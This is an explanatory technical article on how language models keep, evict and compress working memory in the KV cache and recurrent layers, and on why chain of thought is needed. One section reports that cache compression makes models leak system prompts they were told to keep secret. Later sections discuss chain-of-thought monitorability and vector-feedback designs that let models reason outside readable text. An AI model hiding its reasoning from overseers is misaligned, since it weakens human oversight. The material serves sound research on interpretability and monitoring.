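|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Selecting by total attention keeps A and B, selecting by the latest query alone keeps B and D, and selecting by recency keeps C and D. If the model later needs A, only the first rule will have kept it.

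Scores based on past attention also favour entries that were kept in earlier rounds of deletion, because a deleted entry can't receive any more attention. Gould and van den Hengel (2026), in *Back from the Future*, point out that an important fact mentioned once may receive too little attention to be kept. They propose deleting tokens that the model can predict from the text after them.

*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between relevance and redundancy. Later entries often carry information from earlier ones, so the software can delete many entries without losing much. But a password that no recent query has needed may still exist only in its own entries. The paper's method trains a small network to score entries by how well the rest of the cache can replace them. With a quarter of the cache, Qwen3-8B scored 90.1 on RULER,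 a set of long-text tests, 3.7 points below its score with the full cache.

### What reasoning models lose

Wang and colleagues tested how much the score matters by keeping the whole prompt and deleting other entries at random, separately in each head. They compared this method with SnapKV; with R-KV, which adds a penalty for keys that resemble other cached keys; and with the method from *TriAttention* (2026), which predicts how much attention each key will receive and also keeps the prompt. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B, with about a quarter of the usual cache for mathematics and science and a third for programming.

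| Task | Entries kept per head | Full cache | SnapKV | R-KV | TriAttention | Random, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1,024 | 93.9% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 2,048 | 56.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 53.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 4,096 | 64.2% | 41.8% | 49.4% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3,072 | 80.7% | 50.7% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

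Random deletion did about as well as the best scoring method. The larger Qwen3-32B also kept most of its accuracy under random deletion, scoring 89.1% on MATH500 versus 95.0% with the full cache.

Most of the differences between methods came from whether they kept the question. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6% with only a window of recent entries and 84.3% when the software also kept the prompt. Keeping the prompt raised SnapKV's score from 70.3% to 82.9%. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) also found that, with prompts of about 1,920 tokens, no eviction rule reached more than 12% of the full-cache score without protection for parts of the prompt.

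The model's own reasoning is less fragile, partly because the model repeats intermediate results and partly because each head stores its own version of every token. To test the redundancy across heads, Wang and colleagues inserted facts such as "zq = 4729" into real reasoning and controlled which heads kept them. Qwen3-4B recovered the value 3% of the time from the best single head, 60% from the best two and 99% from all eight.

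*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5 to explain why a model can often discard old reasoning. After the model has added 42 and 84, the remaining steps require only the result. The paper's method keeps the prompt and a window of recent tokens. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.2% with full attention, 33.9% with a window of 4,096 tokens and 27.7% with a window of 2,048. But it wrote about 19,000 tokens per problem with full attention, 30,000 with the larger window and 48,000 with the smaller one, presumably in part because it had to redo lost work.

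Reasoning was less robust in *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026), where accuracy was 22% with 70% of the cache kept and zero with 50% kept, for both random and attention-based eviction. Losing the prompt might explain some of this, but the gap between studies is so large that differences in models, tasks or software probably matter too.

Studies also disagree about which score is best. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller budgets and found attention-based rules did best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nemotron-Nano-8B scored 64% with its full cache. With 128 entries, it scored 65% under a version of SnapKV that keeps updating during generation, 22% under H2O and 3% under StreamingLLM. The SnapKV result is hard to interpret because it stayed between 63% and 66% as the budget rose from 128 to 512 entries. If the budget had been limiting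 the model, more entries should have helped.

A learned score may still be useful when space is very tight. In *ForesightKV* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 54.5% on the 2024 AIME with a learned eviction rule and a budget of about 1,000 entries. With R-KV and twice the budget, it scored 44.8%. However, R-KV did worse than random deletion in Wang and colleagues' tests, so this comparison doesn't show that learned scores work better than random deletion.

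### Facts stated once and tasks with many parts

Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model recovered it 84% of the time under R-KV, 2% under TriAttention, 0.4% under SnapKV, and never under random deletion. R-KV probably did well because a passcode's keys are unlike the others in the cache. But TriAttention was usually better than R-KV at ordinary reasoning, so success at exact recall is a poor guide to success there.

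*TriAttention* tested how well a model keeps many intermediate states by having it simulate depth-first search, which follows one branch of a tree to its end and then returns to the unfinished branches. The deeper the tree, the more states the model must keep. With 2,048 entries, accuracy under R-KV fell from about 61% at depth 14 to 31% at depth 16. TriAttention did about as well as the full cache up to depth 16 and fell behind only after depth 18. R-KV was best at finding one unusual fact but worse at keeping a long series of similar states, perhaps because its penalty removes entries that resemble each other.

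A fixed budget may be enough for a long calculation in which the model needs only its latest few results, but it can fail on a shorter task if the model has to recall many earlier details exactly.

### Does the retention rule govern consistency?

Models sometimes give inconsistent answers to related questions about a long text, and *KV Cache as a Reasoning Primitive for Long Context Reasoning* attributes this partly to working memory. Eviction can remove premises, so the retention rule determines which ones the model can still attend to and affects whether its answers agree. The paper concludes that developers should design and report the rule as part of how a model reasons, not only as a way to save memory.

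The best evidence for this comes from *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), which tested system prompts that contained a directive and an order not to reveal the instructions. As compression increased, models increasingly ignored the order and revealed the directive. At very high compression, they revealed less of it because they had lost the directive too. So at intermediate levels, eviction removed the effect of one instruction while leaving the other available, which could easily make a model's behaviour inconsistent.

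But the argument is weaker for the rest of the cache. Once the prompt was protected, choosing reasoning entries at random worked about as well as choosing them by score. The paper's experiment uses passkey retrieval, which is close to the passcode test and so a poor guide to general reasoning. The paper proposes a more relevant test, counting contradictions across related questions, but reports no results from it. Keeping every premise doesn't guarantee consistency either, because interference can make a model with its full cache answer with an outdated value. The measurements support the narrower claim that the retention rule matters when it removes a premise the model cannot recover from anything else.

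### Training a smaller cache

Eviction keeps some entries and deletes others. Another approach is to train the model to produce new entries that summarise the old ones. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's reasoning. After each block of 512 tokens, the software runs up to 256 "pause tokens", special inputs that produce no text but can attend to the whole block. It keeps an average of 128 of their entries per layer and deletes the block's own entries. Training makes the model predict later tokens from these summaries and uses its errors to adjust what the pause tokens store.

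On 446 competition mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 43.0%, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the same data with a full cache, and its answers were about the same length. On 60 of the problems, simple eviction at the same budget lowered scores by 7 to 20 points, and 38% to 58% of attempts reached the length limit. Random deletion lowered scores by 12 points, much more than the 2 to 3 points that Wang and colleagues found on competition mathematics, so how well it works may depend on the model and the details of the method.

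Cartridges are trained caches for a fixed collection of documents. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a follow-up to *Cartridges* (2025), describes how they are made. A model writes questions and answers about pieces of the collection, and a short set of keys and values is then trained until the model makes nearly the same predictions with them as with the text itself. The model's weights do not change. The 2025 paper reports performance equal to having the documents in context, with 38.6 times less memory.

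The text and the weights usually determine the cache, but a cartridge is an exception. Training sets its vectors directly, so there may be no text that would produce them, and an engineer who deletes a cartridge has to train it again. A cartridge is more like material a person has studied in advance than something they are briefly holding in mind.

### A state that overwrites itself

Some models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which store everything in a matrix of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet is a widely used design. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give its update rule:

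$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

$S$ is the stored matrix, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. In *STEPQuant*'s (2026) breakdown of the update, the layer first multiplies the whole matrix by $\alpha_t$, so that old content fades. It then looks up the new key in the matrix and changes the matrix so that the key returns something closer to the new value. $\beta_t$ sets how much of the difference between the returned value and the new value the layer corrects.

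Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the matrix starts at zero. The first item has the key (1, 0) and the value (10, 0). The second has a partly similar key, (0.6, 0.8), and the value (0, 10). After each item, the matrix is:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & -4.8 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the second update, the second key returns (6, 0) instead of (0, 10), so the layer adds the difference, (−6, 10), along that key. The second key then returns exactly (0, 10), but the first key now returns (6.4, 6) instead of (10, 0), because the second item has overwritten part of the first. If $\alpha$ had been 0.5 at the second step, the first key would return (3.2, 6).

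The result depends on how similar the keys are. The second item would have left the first unchanged if its key had been (0, 1), and replaced it completely if its key had been (1, 0). An ordinary cache doesn't update stored items this way.

A fixed-size store can hold only a limited number of items exactly. Items avoid interfering with each other only if their keys are at right angles, and a key with 128 numbers allows at most 128 such directions. Yang and colleagues showed the effect in a model with 1.3 billion parameters that used only Gated DeltaNet layers. The model found a long random identifier 84% of the time in a text of 2,000 tokens but only 28% of the time in one of 4,000. It still recovered a simpler pass key 92% of the time at 8,000 tokens.

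Those results are from 2024, but newer comparisons also find that purely recurrent models do poorly on recall. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a Gated DeltaNet model of the same size averaged 28.1 on six recall-heavy tasks, and 39.1 when combined with sliding-window attention. The rule for fading also affects recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that one design with a fixed rate of decay had almost no recall even with full-attention layers added, while designs that computed the rate from each token did best.

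### Several stores in one model

Many current models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of full-attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 full-attention layers, and Qwen3.8-27B has 48 and 16. Such a model has three kinds of store, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains for the Qwen3.5 series.

| Store | Size | What happens to old content |
|---|---|---|
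| KV cache | Grows with the text | Stays unchanged |
| Recurrent matrix | Fixed | Fades and gives way to new content |
| Convolution history | The last few tokens | Drops out as new tokens arrive |

The convolution history holds features of the last few tokens. A recurrent layer mixes these with the current token's features before updating its matrix. In Qwen3.8-27B, the history covers three tokens, according to *PrefixChain* (2026).

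Software can return to an earlier point in a conversation by cutting a KV cache short. A recurrent matrix cannot be cut this way because each token changes it in place, so the software needs a copy saved at that point. Masking is also incomplete in a hybrid model. When Zhou and colleagues masked outdated records in Qwen3.8-27B, the masks affected only the 16 full-attention layers, and the recurrent layers kept whatever they had already stored.

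Recurrent matrices can also be more sensitive to rounding, because an error in the matrix carries over into later updates. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 models performed almost as well when their cached keys and values were stored at only 4 bits per number. But storing the recurrent matrix at 8 bits per number lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.0% to 34.5% unless the software compensated for rounding errors. A hybrid model that used Mamba-2, a different recurrent design, did not have this problem even at 4 bits.

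The stores also seem to do different jobs. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. They then replaced the output of one group of three recurrent layers at the last token with the output from a prompt about a different word. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question about that word instead. The recurrent layers supplied what to look for, and a full-attention layer looked it up in the cache.

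A mathematical argument also supports combining the two. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) considers a task that requires tracking whether a running count is odd or even and retrieving a stored bit. With numbers of limited precision, a hybrid can solve it in a constant number of written steps. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers has no comparable solution because a fixed-size matrix cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. A model with only attention needs more steps as the task grows.

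A hybrid fits some theories of working memory better than an ordinary transformer does, because it combines a large store of available material with a small, changing state that helps select from it. But the word-pair experiment uses a simple lookup task, and the selected material still sits in a cache that grows without a fixed limit.

### Who or what decides what is forgotten?

Most eviction methods apply a rule that an engineer chose. A sliding window, for example, drops entries based only on distance, however important they are. With AbridgeKV and Cartridges, training determines what the compact entries preserve. In Gated DeltaNet, the model computes how much to fade and overwrite at each token, using weights learned in training.

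People have some deliberate control over what they keep in mind, but they also forget without meaning to, especially when items are similar. Gated DeltaNet comes closest to this because it can selectively replace one association, and associations with similar keys interfere with each other. But its capacity is limited by the number of distinct directions in a matrix, which has no clear relation to the few items that people can hold.

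A store with a fixed size can still count as long-term memory. Zhoubian and colleagues classify recurrent states, unlike the KV cache, as long-term memory because a compressed state can carry information across a very long text. They list interference as a main risk of recurrent states and irreversible loss as a main risk of eviction.

A person can keep a phone number in mind by silently repeating it. Similarly, a reasoning model that restates a result creates new cache entries, which may survive after the old ones are evicted. But the models that Wang and colleagues tested had not been trained to handle eviction, so their repetition was probably part of how they normally reason rather than a strategy for remembering.

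## Why must models write out their reasoning if the cache already remembers?

An ordinary KV cache keeps the keys and values of every token, including those that hold conclusions about earlier text. A model can therefore work through a problem silently by storing the result of each step and continuing from it at the next token, but only for a limited number of steps. This is because a later token can read a stored result only at a higher layer than the one that produced it, and the model has a fixed number of layers. In a standard transformer, the only way to bring a result back to the first layer is to write it as a token.

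### Stored results can only move up

Layer 10 computes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it, which contains the work of layers 1 to 9. Whatever layer 10 adds first appears in the keys and values of layer 11, and a later token can attend to those only in its own layer 11. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write this as the set of earlier results that the computation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ can draw on:

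$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

Here $(t',\ell')$ is the output of layer $\ell'$ at position $t'$. The paper calls stored results "depth-frozen" because they stay in the cache but the model cannot send them back to lower layers for more processing. The cache doesn't hold the top layer's output, since there is no higher layer to compute keys and values from it. The model uses that output to predict the next token and then discards it.

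Li's experiments on stored notes fit this pattern, since heads in later layers read conclusions that had formed lower down.

The restriction exists because it makes training fast. The training text is known in advance, so the software can process all positions at one layer together before moving to the next. If layer 1 needed the top layer's result from the previous token, the software would have to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction has no such benefit during generation, when the software has to work one token at a time anyway.

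### A chain of eight links

Suppose a prompt lists eight links between places (A leads to B, B leads to C, and so on to I) and asks where a person who starts at A ends up after following all eight. Suppose also that the model has four layers, each of which can follow one link.

| Layer | Link followed at the last token | Where the cache stores the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | Keys and values of layer 2 |
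| 2 | B to C | Keys and values of layer 3 |
| 3 | C to D | Keys and values of layer 4 |
| 4 | D to E | Nowhere |

If the model now writes a dot, it can read D from the cache at layer 4 while processing the dot and compute E again, but it has no fifth layer to reach F. If the model writes "E" instead, E enters layer 1, and the four layers follow the links to F, G, H and I.

Real models don't assign one link to each layer, and they can sometimes do better by working on many positions at once. Suppose the prompt lists the links in reverse order, so that each place comes after the places it leads to. In layer 1, the model can find the place two links ahead of every position. In layer 2, it can look up C from A's position. C is two links ahead of A and now holds the place two links beyond C, so A's position reaches four links ahead. Layer 3 reaches eight and layer 4 reaches sixteen. With this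 method, the model could answer the question without writing any steps, but it could not follow seventeen links.

### Many paths, limited depth

In the four-layer model, information can take about 167 million routes through the cache from the first of 1,000 tokens to the top layer at the last one, because each layer can carry it to any later position or leave it where it is. Every route passes through exactly four layers. Extra routes let the model do more calculations at the same time, but a calculation that needs another's result still has to come after it.

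Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each using the result of the one before, between one readable token and the next. Adding up $n$ numbers counts as $\log_2 n$ operations, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Attention adds up values from the whole text, so a longer text makes the chain slightly longer. For Gemma 3 4B with $T$ tokens, the depth is at most:

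$$6036 + 10 \log_2 T$$

The 10 matches two sums over the text in each of the model's five full-attention layers. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 6,206 operations, which is 170 more than for a single token, an increase of less than 3%.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations somewhat differently. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, residual vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as:

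$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds one operation per layer. Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and Sheffield and colleagues found no model with a written chain of thought that exceeds a depth of 17,000. These figures are upper limits because a single matrix multiplication uses many of the operations, so a depth of 6,206 allows far fewer than 6,206 steps of useful reasoning.

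Recurrent layers are a partial exception. Their state at each token depends on their state at the previous one, so a chain of operations can grow from token to token as well as from layer to layer. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the limit for a recurrent network grows with the number of tokens plus the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, which has Gated DeltaNet layers, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. But a recurrent layer still passes its results only to later tokens in the same layer and to higher layers.

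For some problems, more parallel work might be able to replace depth. Complexity theorists widely believe that there are others where it can't, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a general form of planning as an example.

### Chain of thought as working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues define working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) as a system that stores intermediate results so they can be manipulated and reasoned about further. Because only written text can carry information from later layers to earlier ones, they conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory to do a sufficiently difficult task. They see this text as useful for overseeing AI systems because people can understand it by default.

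Like Baddeley's definition, this one requires more than storage. The KV cache partly meets it, since higher layers can further process what lower layers have stored. But only the layers above a stored result can build on it, so the cache is not enough when a task needs more steps than those layers can provide.

In this claim, "sufficiently difficult" refers to the number of steps that must happen in order, which can be very different from how hard a person finds the task. Recalling an obscure fact is hard for most people but may take few steps, while a hundred easy additions, each using the previous answer, take many.

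A model may also write out reasoning that the task doesn't require. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the tendency to do so, and say it is unclear how much of the observed reasoning is due to each. They also warn that even when a task requires a chain of thought, the text may leave out other reasoning that mattered.

### What the theorems say, and what they assume

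*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes the argument for transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number. Without written steps, these models can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. A problem is in AC⁰ if circuits of simple logic gates can solve it at a fixed depth, however long the input is, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. With $T$ written steps, the models can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, provided that their residual vectors have slightly more dimensions for longer inputs. They can do this by writing the value of one gate at each step and looking up earlier values when needed.

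Parity is a simple problem outside AC⁰. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A model can solve it by going through the bits in order and, after each one, writing 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1011, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1.

A few written steps may not be enough. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), letting the number of steps grow only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while letting it grow in proportion to the length adds much more on sequential problems. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

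Their proof assumes hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. It also assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows. Under these conditions, one can set some of the input bits to draw the heads' attention, so that each internal vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits as well determines a written token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bits are still free and that each written token can be determined by fixing 10 of them. Fixing 200 bits then determines a chain of 20 tokens, including the answer, and leaves 800 bits free. Changing any one of those 800 bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so a chain that short must give the wrong answer for some inputs.

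The argument doesn't apply to every task in which all the bits matter. A single attention head can check whether a string contains only ones by looking for a zero. But Amiri and colleagues found that multiplication, finding the median and deciding whether two points in a network are connected all require reasoning chains whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

Real attention heads use softmax and can combine many positions, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Some softmax transformers can compute parity without a chain of thought in principle, although trained ones struggle on long inputs. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models did well if they wrote at least every third running answer. Writing dots instead helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits.

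All these results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't tell from them whether a particular model with dozens of layers can solve a particular problem of ordinary size without writing out its reasoning.

### How much can models do without writing?

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this by making models answer mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems this way, and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the problems it could solve without written reasoning were fairly hard, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (105), though for this one the prompt repeated the problem five times.

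Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt had the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Researchers call such meaningless text filler tokens. Placeholder Latin and repeating the problem worked just as well. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had shown no such benefit, but it found that filler could match a chain of thought on certain tasks. Newer models don't always benefit either. On generated arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

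In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside models that do benefit from filler. The table gives results for DeepSeek V3 with the most helpful filler.

| Task | Example | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
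| Follow two links | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve linked equations | Find one variable from another, then calculate | 31% | 61% |

Kimi K2 also improved on every task for which the paper gives its results. The filler had to come after the question, as expected from the architecture, because cache entries for filler before the question can't contain information about it.

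To check whether the models used what they stored at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues replaced those cache entries with entries from a similar question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave it 13% of the time. The filler entries therefore affected the answer, though they usually didn't decide it alone.

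Filler tokens pass through the same layers as any other tokens, so they don't let a model return a stored result to the first layer. They let it do more work in parallel. For the two atomic numbers, the model can retrieve 74 for tungsten at one position and 6 for carbon at another, then add them at a later position in higher layers. Without filler, it has to do more of this at the same few positions. If spreading the work across positions lets the model finish each step in fewer layers, it can fit in more steps. This may explain the large gain on equations, where the steps have to happen in order. It also suggests that DeepSeek V3 was not making full use of its depth without filler.

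The arrangement of the intermediate results supports this explanation. With filler, the results appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that using filler is more like ordinary processing spread across several tokens than like reasoning in written steps.

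### Feeding vectors back

Engineers can increase the depth of computation for each token, for example by running the same layers several times, as a looped transformer does. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 layers, so looping raises the limit without removing it. Unconfirmed reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

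The number of loops limits the depth only if each loop reads entries from the same or earlier loops. If a late loop overwrote the cache entries that an early loop reads, the next token could begin with the late loop's result. The depth could then grow with every token, even with few loops.

A more direct change is to feed the top layer's output back in as the next input, as Meta's COCONUT does instead of choosing a token. The four-layer model could then return E to layer 1 without writing it and continue to I. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the opaque depth is multiplied by the number of these steps if people cannot interpret the output vectors. For a model with the depth of Gemma 3 4B, a thousand steps would raise the limit from 6,206 to about 6.2 million.

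The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and feeds back the vector as well. It combines them with two trained matrices:

$$\text{next input} = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

$h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's output at the previous position, and $e_t$ is the vector for the token the model has just chosen. The function $\sigma$ turns each number in $W^G e_t$ into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the earlier result returns to the first layer.

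Wang and colleagues trained models of this kind with 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, one trained on 200 billion tokens scored 67.9% on GSM8K with feedback and 64.5% with feedback switched off. An ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens scored 62.9%, though its pretraining used about a fifth less computation. Before instruction tuning, feedback also often shortened the models' written reasoning, as expected if the vector carries results that the model would otherwise have to write. This shortening was weaker after training on examples of ordinary written reasoning. The gains are modest and the models are small, so these results don't show how much the design could help a large model.

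Wang and colleagues say that feedback does not make the total depth of generation grow faster, while Sheffield and colleagues list the same design among those that could greatly increase depth. The two statements are compatible. Written tokens already let an ordinary transformer build a chain of any length, and feedback adds a second chain of the same length. But the second chain doesn't pass through readable text, so the model could do more reasoning without writing it down.

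Feedback also makes it harder to rebuild a deleted cache. The text and weights still determine the cache, but ordinary prefill no longer reproduces it, because each generated token's entries depend on the vector from the previous token. The software must either replay the text one token at a time or approximate the cache. In a test on four mathematics solutions, three passes over the whole text gave keys and values within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.9% of positions.

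Newer designs feed back more than the final vector. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also feeds back the outputs of individual parts of the network, so lower layers can use what deeper layers computed for the previous token.

### How text and cache divide the work

In a standard transformer, the keys and values of written reasoning are held in the cache, and the model reads them just as it reads those of the prompt. Writing also provides a way back to the first layer, where each new token starts a pass through the whole network with access to everything in the cache. This may be why reasoning in text helped models act on a corrected field even though old notes were still in the cache.

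Each token returns very little information to the first layer. A token chosen from 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer's output in Gemma 3 4B takes up about 41,000 bits at 2 bytes per number. The token can still be enough, because the layers get the rest of the information from the cache. In the chain of eight links, the model had to write only the letter E before giving its answer, because the list of links was still in the cache.

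## Can a model hold a thought that it has not written down?

A person can pick a number, keep it secret and answer questions about it. Language models that agree to do this mostly behave as if they had picked nothing. Their architecture would still let them store a choice in the cache entries for their reply and use it at later tokens. Researchers who looked inside models have found representations of words the models had not written, and these affect what the models write next. Some models can detect that researchers altered their internal state earlier in a conversation, but they are much worse at identifying what the researchers added.

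### Three tests with hidden answers

In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that N-back tests don't measure a model's working memory, because the letters stay in the text and the model can look back at them. They designed three tests in which the text never contains the key information, and tried them on models from 2024 and early 2025.

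The first test is a guessing game. Every conversation began with the same scripted exchange, in which a user asks the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and the model confirms that it has one. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1, in 200 separate runs, and did the same for every number up to 10. If $p_i$ is the share of "yes" answers for the number $i$, an honest player must satisfy:

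$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = 1$$

This holds because, for any choice, the answer to exactly one of the ten questions is yes. A person who picks 7 in 40% of games and 3 in the other 60% has $p_7 = 0.4$ and $p_3 = 0.6$, and the other eight values are zero.

Of the 17 models, seven never answered "yes", and four others did so so rarely that their sums were below 0.05. The sums for the other six ranged from 0.205 for o3-mini to 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to 1, with 0.980, followed by one version of GPT-4o with 1.085. Models answered "yes" most often to 7, which is also a favourite with people.

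In the second test, the model is told to imagine an object and then answers up to 250 questions that compare it with familiar things, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A trial ends when two answers contradict each other. The paper gives results for only two models. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173, most often after 20 to 40 questions.

The third test is a mathematical magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats them to make eight, and moves some from the front to the back. If the numbers are 2, 5, 3 and 8 and the model moves one, the sequence becomes 5, 3, 8, 2, 5, 3, 8, 2. The model then moves the first three numbers into the middle, which leaves a 2 at the front and another at the end. It sets the first 2 aside and makes further moves and removals that always leave the other 2. The model passes if it reports the same number for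 the one it set aside and the one left at the end.

Without written reasoning, most models passed less than 6% of 150 trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, passed 26%. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 2.7% to 32% when it could reason step by step. Among models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 passed every trial, but o4-mini passed 36%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have no functional working memory and attribute this to a "fundamental architectural deficiency". Their results support the conclusion better than the explanation.

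### What would a stored number look like?

A sum other than 1 shows that something is wrong, but a sum of 1 doesn't show that the model has stored a number. Here are three ways a player might answer.

| How the player answers | "Yes" to 7 | "Yes" to each other number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stored 7 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Picks a new number at random after each question | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

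The second player gets a perfect score without remembering anything. A reasoning model could easily do the same, because it can pick a number in the reasoning it writes after receiving the question.

Because the opening is scripted, all 2,000 runs of a model begin with the same text and, apart from rounding, the same cache. If that cache contains a chosen number, it is the same number in every run, and the model should answer like the first player. The model could store the choice in the entries for the words confirming that it has thought of an integer, much as Li's models stored conclusions about a rule at later tokens. It would then only have to compare the number in a later question with the stored one.

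So the architecture allows a model to keep a secret number, but it restricts how the model can choose one, a restriction people don't have. Only the choice of tokens is random, so two runs can hold different secret numbers only if their texts already differ, for instance because one reply begins with "Got it" and the other with "Okay".

Most of the models clearly didn't keep a number. Even GPT-4o's sum was close to 1 only for the range 1 to 10. It was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A sum of 2.18 over three numbers means that the model said "yes" to at least two of them in many runs. But this shows only that the model did not use a stored choice reliably. Its training may never have encouraged it to make one, since a model can usually continue such a conversation plausibly by denying that the user has guessed right.

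The other two tests are harder to interpret. In a control for the object test, Huang and colleagues named the object in every question, so GPT-4o had nothing to remember. It still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 trials, compared with 173 when it had to imagine the object. Most of the failures therefore probably have a cause other than memory, such as errors in comparing objects. Those errors are more likely to produce a contradiction as the questions accumulate.

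In the magic trick, a model can pass without holding any numbers by giving the same number twice. It can also store all four numbers correctly and still fail, because each step uses the result of the previous one, and a model that doesn't write out its steps may run out of layers. The large gains from written reasoning are consistent with this explanation.

### Looking for words the model could say

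A model's answers alone can't show whether it is holding a number or word it hasn't written. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such words inside the company's Claude models (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They were testing for a counterpart to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that holds a small amount of information and makes it available to many specialised processes.

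Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model says now or later. For layer $\ell$, they compute:

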